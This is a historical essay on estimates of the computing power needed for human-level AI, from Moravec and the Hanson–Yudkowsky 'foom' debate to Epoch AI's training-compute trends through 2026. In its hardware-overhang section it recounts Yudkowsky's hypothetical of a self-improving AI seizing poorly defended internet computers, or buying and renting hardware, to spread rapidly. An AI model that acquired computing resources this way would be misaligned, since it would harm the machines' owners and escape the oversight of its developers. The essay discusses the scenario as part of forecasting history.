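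Computers of any price first reached 10^13 FLOP/s in 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator easily exceeded it. But GCN (2004), a trade publication for government computing, reported that machines near the top of the supercomputer ranking typically cost between $25 million and $200 million. Virginia Tech's cluster of Macintoshes, built for $5.2 million, was the first to reach 10^13 at Moravec's price. TOP500 (2003) reported its measured speed that November as 10.28 × 10^12 FLOP/s and called it the third system ever to exceed 10^13. So Moravec's condition was met by the end of 2003, about six years before his deadline.

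The year 2008 fits a different condition, that a well-funded AI group could realistically hope for time on a fast enough computer. The slowest machine in the ranking achieved 9.0 × 10^12 FLOP/s in June 2008 and 12.64 × 10^12 in November, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2008), so by then at least 500 computers of that speed were in use. Yudkowsky named no machine, so it is hard to tell whether he meant this condition. The fastest computer of 2008 was a hundred times faster than Moravec's target.

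None of this hardware was running an artificial mind, and Moravec had not expected it to. He doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their computers cost about $1,000, and he expected home computers to reach 10^14 operations per second before 2030.

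The figure of $1,000 is oddly low. Grace calculated that a $1,000 brain that did useful work for forty hours a week over a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour. A computer that replaced a $50-an-hour worker around the clock for three years would be worth about $1 million, so she expected someone to build an AI by the time the hardware had fallen to that price. Hall had also used $1 million, which he took as the value of a good decision-maker to a company. By his price table, the hardware for an AI with efficient programs was already affordable in 2006, and he wrote that "We only need to know how to program it". David Villa, another commentator on Moravec's paper, asked why nobody would spend $20 million simply to prove that machine intelligence was possible. Moravec answered that it would take hundreds of millions, and that governments saw nothing in AI comparable to the atomic bomb.

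Raising the threshold from $1,000 to $1 million brings the date forward by a decade or more, which allowed Grace to test Moravec's estimate. She used a formula from Sandberg and Bostrom to convert his MIPS into about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and found that this cost about $3 an hour in 2015. It had cost less than a person paid $100 an hour since about 2009. If Moravec's count was right and hardware mattered much more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution". Since no such revolution had happened, either the count was too low for the programs people could write, or the programs were the real obstacle. The higher counts could not yet be tested this way, because 10^16 FLOP/s still cost about $1,000 an hour, and the emulations cost between $100,000 and $1 trillion an hour.

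### Did Moravec predict AI for 2010?

In a dialogue in Yudkowsky's essay, an imaginary Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive around 2010. If the real Moravec had said this, his compute estimate would clearly have been too low. Several readers told Yudkowsky that he had misread Moravec's book.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, traced the claim to the sentence about the $10 million supercomputer. He read the surrounding text as putting AI's large effects between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. The essayist Gwern Branwen pointed to the 1998 paper, in which Moravec predicted cheap hardware in the 2020s. Branwen argued that Moravec treated hardware as a prerequisite and didn't say how long the research would then take. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, skimmed *Mind Children* and found a forecast of human-equivalent computing power in a personal computer within forty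 years, or by about 2028. Moravec also seemed to predict in the book that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years. Yudkowsky conceded only that Moravec might have improved on his 1988 argument by 1998.

Although the date of 2010 is wrong, Moravec did predict intelligent machines as well as hardware. Lukas Finnveden, another commentator, quoted a passage from the book in which Moravec says that a thousandfold error in his ratio of neurons to computations would shift "the predicted arrival time of fully intelligent machines" by only twenty years. Moravec's date for such machines therefore moved with his hardware forecast. In 1998 he told Villa that he was happy to work patiently "towards AI around 2020", and for 2010 he hoped for robots with roughly a lizard's ability to see and move. He was betting that the software would be ready at about the time the hardware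 became cheap.

### The cost of finding the program

Moravec supported that bet with evidence from mobile robots. In his experience, a program needed 1 MIPS to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complicated grey patches, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Mobile robots could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, but a decade later they were driving across the country on computers perhaps a hundred times faster. He concluded that processing power determined the pace of AI progress, and that human abilities would become achievable as it grew.

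In the same commentary, Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, offered Japan's Fifth Generation project as a counterexample. The project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but not much had come of it. He thought that speed was necessary but that a mind also needed the right structure, which nobody knew how to build. Moravec replied that nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence with a brain about a thousandth the size of a human's, yet AI researchers had been trying with computers that fell short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million. Their failures were therefore to be expected, but it doesn't follow that they would have succeeded with faster machines.

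Hanson pressed Moravec on what determined the pace of AI progress. The proposal to give supercomputers to a few researchers assumed that progress depended on the median researcher's computer. If it depended instead on the fastest computer that anyone in AI could use, Moravec had to show that this computer had also not become faster from 1960 to 1990, but his evidence mostly concerned typical machines.

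Moravec answered with a small model. He assumed that a researcher and a 100-MIPS workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would then have enough power in year 20. If the field dismissed half of them and spent the money on hardware, the date would move to year 19, and if it kept only 125, to year 17. Ten researchers with supercomputers would have enough power in year 14. But he did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, because many contributions depend on luck and luck, he wrote, depends on having enough lottery tickets.

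With this answer he gave up the simple version of his thesis, because the arrival of AI now depended on how many experiments its discovery would take as well as on the speed of the brain. Hanson pointed this out and asked for the number of trials, the cost of each, and how the number of trials grew with the number of researchers. He noted that without some penalty for adding people late, the model implied that the field should stop work at once and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

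Moravec's only estimate of the number of trials was an upper limit from nature. He estimated that evolution had produced intelligence in at most 10^18 "survival experiments", failures included, and he took comfort from this because it showed that the search was finite. He did not multiply this number by the compute needed for each trial. At the 100 MIPS he assigned to a housefly, simulating one animal for one day takes about 10^13 operations, so 10^18 such trials would take about 10^31. A computer performing 10^14 operations per second would need three billion years to run them. Moravec expected engineers to skip most of the search, since they could think ahead and peek at nature's answers, but his estimate of the compute needed to run an intelligent machine doesn't show how much of the search would remain.

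He recognized that training a program takes more computing power than running it. A robot's program could learn on a large computer at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside the robot, and the manufacturer could then copy the trained program into every robot. He gave no total, but a thousand times 10^14 operations per second is 10^17, and a year of training at that speed comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, ten times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Of those who estimated the brain's operations in this period, he came closest to giving an estimate of training compute.

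Bostrom expected the finished program to have a toddler's ability to learn and then to need an education. If it learned at human speed for twenty years, his two figures for the brain would imply between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^25 operations of training. He never did this sum, because he thought the obstacle was the learning method. In 1997 he wrote that backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial neural networks, worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". He hoped neuroscience would find the brain's own learning rules by about 2012, but OpenAI later trained GPT-3 with backpropagation.

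## The claim that insight matters more than hardware (1996 to 2013)

Yudkowsky, like Moravec and Bostrom, began with a calculation about computer speed. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he first wrote as a teenager in 1996, he asked what would happen if computing speed doubled every two years and computers then took over the research. An AI that worked as fast as human researchers would need two years for the first doubling. It would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, computing speed would grow without limit within four years. In one version of the essay, he also calculated a date, 2021, by comparing the computers of the time with an estimate of the brain's raw processing power and applying the doubling time.

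Yudkowsky (1998) soon played this calculation down. In a mailing-list message headed *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, he wrote that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. It assumed without justification that the doublings would continue forever, and it ignored the possibility that machines would become more intelligent as well as faster. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself until it was smarter than people. When he announced the plan on 1 January 2000, he set a target date of 2010, provided that work started soon. He can hardly have thought, then, that AI had to wait for the computers of 2021.

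Yudkowsky still expected hardware to set some limit. A correspondent calculated that $10,000 would soon buy twice the computing power that Yudkowsky had named as the minimum for developing a seed AI. In *Re: The Dazzle Effect: Staring into the Singularity*, a reply from about 2001 that is apparently his own, Yudkowsky answered that he had made up the number as an example, and that it was a minimum for development and had nothing to do with matching a human. If human equivalence were that cheap, he added, "we probably really would have AI by now, software problem or no". Grace reasoned similarly in 2015, when she took the absence of a robot revolution as evidence against Moravec's estimate.

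By 2008 Yudkowsky had changed his mind. That autumn he and Hanson began a long argument on the blog they shared, and in 2011 they continued it in person. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, many of the comments and several later essays. They disagreed mainly about "foom", the possibility that a single AI would improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson put the chance of a hand-coded AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful below 1%, and Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Compute was a side issue, but it was important because an AI that needs much more hardware to become smarter has to buy, steal or build it, which takes time and attracts attention.

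On page 19 of the book, Yudkowsky recalls that he used to talk about Moore's law and the date when "human-equivalent hardware" would arrive. He stopped when he realised that a count of the brain's operations applies only to a program that copies the brain's algorithms. Human engineers writing for fast processors would do things differently, which he says "would toss the numbers out the window".

### A mind on a desktop computer

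He gave his own guess in a comment on pages 256 and 257. He credited Moravec with correctly predicting the supercomputers of 2008, but suspected that Moravec had set the requirement for human-level intelligence too high. He thought one could build a mind roughly as formidable as a human's on a desktop computer of 2008, or "maybe even a desktop computer from 1996", and that a substantially smaller computer would probably be enough if a superintelligence designed the program. He called this a very rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it".

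Yudkowsky's guess was far below Moravec's figure in *Mind Children*, which was 10^13 operations per second. The main processor of a good desktop computer in 2008 could perform between 10^10 and 10^11 FLOP/s, or 100 to 1,000 times less. That of a 1996 desktop could perform at most about 2 × 10^8 FLOP/s, or at least about 50,000 times less. The guess also conflicts with the message from about 2001. If a 1996 desktop was enough, the hardware for human equivalence had been cheap for years, and the lack of AI was no longer evidence about hardware.

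One of his reasons was that evolution is a poor designer. On page 609 he points out that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Psychologists have documented many other errors in human reasoning, and people do science with brains that evolved largely for modelling and outwitting other people. Hanson replied that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and use of resources, and that the documented biases may not do much harm in the choices people typically face. People's weakness at arithmetic and formal logic is also poor evidence of how many operations a program needs to see, talk or plan. Computers already did arithmetic and logic well, but in 2008 they were far worse than people at seeing, talking and planning.

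His other reason was that neurons are slow. A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so the brain can take only about a hundred consecutive steps in that time. A 2-gigahertz processor runs twenty million cycles in the time a neuron takes to fire once. Yudkowsky suspected (page 266) that the brain uses billions of neurons in parallel mostly to make up for this slowness, by looking up stored results instead of computing them. If so, a well-designed program on a mid-sized computer cluster might think much faster than a person, even if the cluster performed fewer operations in total.

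This argument has some merit, because one fast processor can imitate many slow ones by taking their steps in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible. An operation on a fast machine is therefore worth at least as much as an operation in the brain, but nobody knows how much more. Neural networks, the programs that later worked best, don't show how much more, because they run on graphics chips that perform thousands of multiplications at once. Developers took the brain's parallel approach and left the possible advantages of long serial computation mostly unexplored.

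In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report that closes the debate book, Yudkowsky (2013) also compared humans with chimpanzees. He noted that human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly under strong pressure. He argued that if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a modern human, the process would probably have been much shorter. He ranked better-designed minds first among ways to get more thinking done, bigger or faster minds second, and more minds last.

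Hanson explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees differently. He thought humans pulled ahead because language and free hands let them accumulate culture, which brings only small benefits until a species has enough of it to build on. On this view, a person's brain need not contain any powerful algorithm that a chimpanzee's lacks.

Even if Yudkowsky was right about chimpanzees, the comparison doesn't support the desktop guess. It shows that evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to a human with about four times the hardware, but not how much hardware human intelligence requires in total. By the measure Moravec used in 1998, a chimpanzee's brain already performs about 2.5 × 10^13 operations per second, over 100,000 times as many as a 1996 desktop.

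The same report contains an argument that implies growing demand for hardware. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If better algorithms had only let it do the same thinking with fewer neurons, brains would have shrunk, saving energy. They grew instead, so the better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky saw that this also applies to computers, where better algorithms and more hardware each raise the value of the other. Anyone who followed this reasoning through would have expected the first really successful AI methods to set off a rush to buy computers.

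Yudkowsky instead concluded from it that intelligence had not required exponential increases in computing power, since brains had grown only modestly, and that software had mattered more than hardware in evolution as well as in AI. He considered it "entirely pointless" to predict AI by plotting Moore's law, because every improvement in algorithms changes the value of hardware, so there could be no fixed amount of it at which AI becomes possible. That is a fair criticism of forecasters who watched for the first machine to reach 10^14 operations per second, and it applies equally to a guess about desktop computers.

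He admitted that he knew relatively little about size as a kind of investment. One way he listed that an intelligence explosion might begin was for somebody with money to run reasonably scalable algorithms on an unprecedented amount of hardware. In a footnote, he imagined an incautious group that gets excited about early results and gives its AI a hundred thousand times as much computing power. He thought this was possible but expected AI to be mostly about algorithms.

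### Hanson's case for hardware and content

Hanson set out the opposite view in a post he wrote after the live debate. He argued that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough for researchers to apply old methods "more vigorously" (p. 497). He gave new architectures, meaning new basic designs for a mind, only a small part of the credit. One of his examples was Watson, the IBM program that had just beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by combining many small contributions. He also cited an essay by Peter Norvig of Google about large amounts of data beating elegant theories. He predicted that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources" (p. 498).

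His reasons came largely from economics. Studies of innovation show that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and that broadly useful inventions are rare and usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so a single insight that improved all of it would be extraordinarily broad. He also cited a common opinion among older AI researchers that proposals for new architectures nearly always rearrange old ones.

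Hanson used "content" to mean what a mind knows, as opposed to how it is organised. He took the idea partly from Doug Lenat, who had concluded from his program *Eurisko* that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. Lenat's team built his next project, Cyc, by typing in facts about the world by hand. Hanson thought Cyc was promising, but Yudkowsky considered it so empty that he would not fear it even on a computer the size of the Moon.

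Hanson expected that brain emulations would probably come before hand-coded AI and would take between two and six decades. Emulation needs the most compute of any route. Even a fairly simple emulation, at 10^18 FLOP/s, needs ten million times what a fast desktop processor of 2008 could supply. But Hanson didn't estimate how much compute a human-level mind would need, so people who credit him with being right about compute are crediting his view of what would drive progress.

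### Hardware overhang

If ordinary computers are enough for AI and only the program is missing, the number of machines that could run it grows every year the program remains unwritten. Writers on AI risk call this a hardware overhang. Shulman, who had contributed guest posts to the 2008 debate, examined its consequences with Sandberg in a 2010 paper, *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*. They observed that the difficulty of the software, often given as a reason to expect AI later, is also a reason to expect a more abrupt change. By the time the program is complete, hardware may have become cheap enough to run many copies of it, or to run them much faster than a person thinks. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave hardware overhang as one reason human-level AI might quickly turn into superintelligence.

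Yudkowsky had described a version of this in 2008. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet, or earns money and rents more machines. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it improve only ten times as fast, he argued, the fifty years would shrink to five, and each later improvement would benefit all of its new hardware. He noted that human evolution took about five million years to enlarge the brain fivefold, whereas an AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

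The size of the overhang depends on how much compute one assumes the first AI needs to run. If Yudkowsky's guess was right, hundreds of millions of people already owned a sufficient machine in 2008. If the first AI had to be an emulation at 10^18 FLOP/s, there was no overhang, because the fastest supercomputer that year was about a thousand times too slow.

A different kind of overhang appears when training takes far more compute than running. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3 over ninety days, the training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP would have needed hardware working at about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. One copy of the model needs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s to work at reading speed, so the same hardware could have run nearly 30,000 copies on the day training ended. The real number would be lower, because chips are usually less efficient at running a model than at training it. But a developer who needs an enormous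 computer to train an AI will then be able to run thousands of copies on it. So even if Hanson is right that AI needs a lot of hardware, it could still arrive abruptly.

### The verdict of 2023

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), published ten years after the debate book, the blogger 1a3orn judged each disagreement by which man's readers would have been more surprised by later events. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, which language models have far surpassed, and somewhat better in expecting AI before emulations. Hanson did better on several other questions, including compute, and a little better overall.

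1a3orn's main evidence on compute is AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that people usually treat as the start of the deep-learning boom. Its most important feature was that it ran on graphics chips, rather than any particular algorithm. The chips allowed its creators to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have, in about a week. In 1a3orn's account, nearly all later progress depended on continued growth in computing power, and anyone who had believed Yudkowsky would have found the years from 2012 to 2020 extremely surprising. AlexNet fits Hanson's sentence very well, because neural networks were an old method and graphics chips let researchers apply it more vigorously.

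Some of the evidence in 1a3orn's review is flawed. The review quotes Hanson as saying that AI successes come from cheaper hardware, but leaves out the word "Most", which makes his claim stronger than it was. It also says that even the machine bought by Keen Technologies, a start-up known for using little compute, would have been the fastest supercomputer in the world in 2008 "by a wide margin". This overstates the machine's speed, because TOP500 ranks supercomputers on high-precision arithmetic, while AI machines reach their advertised speeds with much less precise numbers. The machine is still far more powerful than any desktop of 2008, so the correction does little to help Yudkowsky.

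Yudkowsky had already given his answer in a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which 1a3orn quotes. He agreed that much of the interesting recent work had used huge amounts of compute and that this might well continue. But he attributed this to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science", meaning that they had not found the efficient program. 1a3orn found this odd given Yudkowsky's call for an international ban on large clusters of AI chips, since a ban would push researchers towards better algorithms. But the two positions are compatible, because a ban can delay AI development if researchers currently depend on large clusters, even if a better method would make the clusters unnecessary.

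This defence works for the desktop guess, since nobody has shown that a smaller program could not do as well. Running a finished mind may also take very little compute compared with the training and failed experiments needed to find it. But the defence does not work for the forecast, because in the debate Yudkowsky also described how AI would come about, and he took seriously the idea that a small team with a few deep insights could build it. In 2006 the Singularity Institute was still asking for money to create a self-improving AI itself. People who planned on that basis would have expected the decisive progress to come from outside the groups with the most hardware, and they would have been wrong for at least the next decade.

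Hanson's emphasis on content also bears on training compute. A language model gets its knowledge from an enormous quantity of human writing, and most of the arithmetic in its main training run goes into processing that text. Yudkowsky pointed to contrary evidence in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. 1a3orn considered the broader question unsettled, but noted that GPT-4 and similar models were the most general AI systems so far and depended heavily on human content.

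### The 286 and the home computer of 1995

Yudkowsky's remark about the 286 and the 1995 home computer answered a question from Ngo in their discussion, about how much people could get out of existing hardware by improving only the algorithms. The remark is therefore about the limits of efficiency, not the hardware the first AI would need. His guess at how little hardware could eventually be enough, a 1995 home computer, had barely changed since 2008, when he mentioned a 1996 desktop. Deep learning had given him no reason to change it, but it is hard to say what evidence would have.

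The 286's physical limits do count against it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considers two of them in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. One is that the chip is too slow to process every pixel of live video. Even modest video, at 640 by 480 pixels and thirty frames a second, contains about 9 million pixels per second, while a 286 executes only one to three million instructions in that time. This rules out a mind that examines the whole picture, but a program might look closely at a small part of it, much as the eye does, or do without sight altogether, as Turing allowed for his own machine in 1950.

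The objection from memory is harder to answer. Byrnes estimates that 9,000 memorised books, efficiently compressed, would take about 3 gigabytes. At that rate, the 286's limit of 16 megabytes would hold about fifty books, with no space left for the program. Even Turing's estimate for the imitation game, 125 megabytes, is about eight times that limit. A program can sometimes save memory by recomputing results instead of storing them, but Byrnes doubts that a processor this slow could recompute enough. A home computer of 1995 typically had no more than 16 megabytes of main memory either, though its hard disk held many times more.

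### Byrnes's single graphics card

Byrnes thinks the dispute about such old machines has little practical importance, and he makes a more moderate claim about the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that was new when he wrote in January 2023 and performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He starts from Carlsmith's estimate that between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second. He lowers the top of this range to 10^14 because he thinks Carlsmith assumed too many synapses and too high a firing rate. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 FLOP for each signal, and Byrnes settles on 1. This gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, which is about what the card can do.

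He regards that as a generous upper limit because it assumes that the program imitates the brain signal by signal. Simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies two numbers takes a computer vastly longer than multiplying them directly. Byrnes expects a program that uses the brain's learning methods without simulating its neurons to need perhaps a hundred times less computation, though he says he has no justification for that number.

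In December 2025 Byrnes added an illustration from old video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to reproduce it perfectly on a PC struggled even at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times the speed. Less faithful imitations had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The two PC speeds differ by a factor of 120, close to the factor Byrnes had assumed for the brain. The example also shows the difficulty with his argument, because the programmers of the less faithful imitations knew which details of the console they could ignore, and some games still needed special corrections, while nobody yet knows which details of the brain can be ignored.

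Byrnes's estimate of memory is less secure. He supposed that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, and that this would fit into 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. An RTX 4090 can read that amount from its memory a hundred times a second, which he considered enough for thinking at human speed. In June 2024 he partly withdrew the figure after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes now felt comfortable only with an upper limit of 100 gigabytes. He kept his 75% confidence in the card, but it has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so a mind near the new limit would not fit on it.

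Other people's estimates of the compute needed are much higher. Jacob Cannell, who has also written about brain-like AI, told Byrnes that training such a system would take about a thousand graphics cards, mainly for their memory. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 people estimated how much compute it would take to run a human-level system five years after one was first demonstrated. Their median was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 3,000 times Byrnes's upper limit. Byrnes suggests that some of them were imagining a much bigger version of today's language models. He agrees that such a model might pass the Metaculus test, but doubts that it could meet his own standard of doing original science as well as von Neumann.

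If Byrnes is right about the card, there is already a large hardware overhang. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that developing advanced AI sooner would be safer, partly because less spare compute would be available when it arrived. Byrnes replies that it is too late to avoid the overhang because, by his account, people had already bought about 130,000 of these cards, mostly to play games at home.

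Byrnes even considers it possible to train such a mind on similar hardware. Becoming a competent engineer by age twenty takes about twenty times as much brain activity as one year of an engineer's work. At 10^14 FLOP/s, twenty years of learning comes to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 falls far short of von Neumann's abilities, so the methods of 2020 were clearly not good enough to do this. Byrnes is "quite confident that important new AI ideas are needed". He thinks the most likely way for his estimate to be far too low is that researchers will miss one of the brain's principles that saves many orders of magnitude of computation, build a human-level AI without it by using far more hardware, and still not have found it several years later.

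## How much compute AI training has used (2010 to 2026)

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained the image-recognition network AlexNet with about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI trained the language model Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a billion times as much. Earlier forecasters had made almost no estimates of training compute, because most had considered only the computing speed needed to run a finished AI.

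### AlexNet and the uncertainty of the estimates

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet in a 2012 contest for programs that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per photograph, and AlexNet missed the right category about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the next best entry. The three researchers trained the network, which had 60 million parameters, on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two gaming graphics cards for five to six days. They wrote that their results would probably improve if they simply waited for faster cards and bigger datasets.

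At the speed it reached in 2005, IBM's BlueGene/L supercomputer could have done all of AlexNet's training in about an hour. But AlexNet's training photographs came from ImageNet, a collection first presented in 2009, and few AI researchers could have booked a supercomputer for the many failed attempts that come before a success. Graphics cards at about $500 each gave a small group its own research compute, which Moravec had lacked in the 1970s.

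AlexNet's creators published both its design and the hardware they used, so it is a good test of the two ways of estimating training compute. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 post better known as "AI and Compute", works through both. The first counts operations. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition, to process one image. That makes two FLOP each, and the backward pass triples the total. The network saw the whole collection 90 times:

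1.2 million images × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

The second method starts from the chips. Each card could perform at most 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and OpenAI assumed that it achieved a third of this in practice, a fraction called utilisation:

2 cards × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

The agreement is closer than should usually be expected. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the institute fills its database, utilisation in large runs is typically 30 to 50%. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, to avoid guessing the utilisation.

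Developers of the largest models now rarely publish enough for either calculation. Epoch gives its estimates a 90% range of a factor of 3 either way when the developer has reported the details, 10 when Epoch has to resolve an ambiguity, and 31 when it has to guess the main inputs. Its example of the last case is GPT-4, whose hardware and training time it inferred from second-hand reports. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and a factor of 31 either way would run from twice GPT-3's compute to more than Grok 4's. Elsewhere, Epoch has rated this estimate as more certain, and the low end seems very unlikely.

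When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, using a curve fitted to well-documented models. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of its lists gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and another gives 2.1 × 10^26, so a threefold difference between models from two companies that don't disclose their compute may not be real. Errors of this size matter little compared with the billionfold growth in the largest runs since AlexNet.

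### From Moore's law to fivefold growth a year

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Nineteen of the systems date from before 2010, and the earliest, from 1952, used about 3 × 10^4 FLOP. The trend reached about 2 × 10^14 FLOP by the end of that period. It doubled roughly every 21 months, close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth partly answers Hanson's question to Moravec about whether the best computers available to AI had also stood still from 1960 to 1990. Notable learning systems do seem to have benefited from better hardware, although 19 systems in almost six decades are thin evidence, and training compute also rises when researchers train a program for longer.

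The first widely noticed estimate of the growth that followed was too high. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez compared 15 systems in a 2018 post for OpenAI and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. In a guest post for AI Impacts, Carey (2018) correctly argued that experiments would quickly become unaffordable if compute kept growing at that rate. Had the trend continued from AlphaGo Zero, a training run in July 2025 would have taken about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, more than 40,000 times as much as Grok 4.

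Sevilla and colleagues used about ten times as much data as OpenAI and found a doubling time of about six months. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, a summary of their study, concludes that many analyses based on OpenAI's figure had overstated the pace by roughly a factor of two. Sevilla and colleagues thought a small sample that mixed two groups of systems had misled OpenAI. From late 2015, starting with an earlier version of AlphaGo, a few companies trained models with 10 to 100 times more compute than usual. A single trend line is too steep if it runs through ordinary systems before that date and these much larger ones after it.

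AlphaGo Zero is also an awkward endpoint because most of its training compute was used to generate data by playing against itself. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, only about 1,400 times AlexNet's total. This large revision may come from a decision about whether to count those games.

Sevilla and colleagues underestimated compute growth for the very largest models. They estimated that it was doubling only every ten months, though they warned that this slower pace might be noise in a small sample. Extended to mid-2025, that rate gives about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a thirtieth of what Grok 4 used. In 2024, Epoch AI used three times as many estimates, stopped separating ordinary models from giant ones, and tracked the ten models that had used the most compute at any given time. It found that their compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010 to May 2024, slowing to a factor of about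 four a year after 2018.

Epoch's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that the experiments of 2010 were tiny compared with the hardware people already owned, so researchers could scale them up very quickly until a run needed about 10^22 FLOP. Beyond that, companies had to build dedicated clusters. If this is right, part of the rapid growth after AlexNet came from using up spare hardware, which is consistent with the estimate that BlueGene/L would have needed an hour to train AlexNet.

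These are Epoch's figures for some of the best-known models:

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | University of Toronto | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1 |
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 38 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 4,000 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 660,000 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5 million |
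| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 45 million |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 740 million |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 billion |

Another Epoch list puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, almost level with Grok 4. Training compute for language models grew especially fast at first, about 9.5 times a year from 2017 to 2024, because they started far behind game-playing and vision systems. They caught up around 2020, with GPT-3. Compute for the largest language models then grew about five times a year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gives that rate in its November 2026 update.

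### More money, more chips and longer runs

Most of this growth came from spending. By Epoch AI's figures, the cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5 times a year, while AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth of 5.2 times a year, which is about how fast training compute has grown. Measured in orders of magnitude, bigger budgets therefore account for about three-quarters of the growth and cheaper computing for one-quarter. Epoch's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that the compute cost of a final training run had already roughly tripled every year from 2009 to 2022.

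Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three sources. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, companies used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. The larger number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, the longer runs for a third, and the faster chips for the rest. Someone who had extrapolated chip speeds alone, as Moravec and Kurzweil more or less did, would have missed most of the growth.

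Adding chips took engineering as well as money, because thousands of chips help only if they can train the same model at once. According to OpenAI's post, most large results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics cards, and those from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Adding more chips then brought diminishing returns until researchers found ways to divide the work further, such as processing much larger batches of examples before each update to the model's parameters.

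Training runs cannot keep getting longer for many more years. A company that starts a very long run commits itself to the chips and methods available at the start, so a competitor that waits a few months can use better ones and still finish first. Epoch AI calculates that this makes runs of more than about nine months not worthwhile, and that leading models will reach this limit around 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, companies would have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

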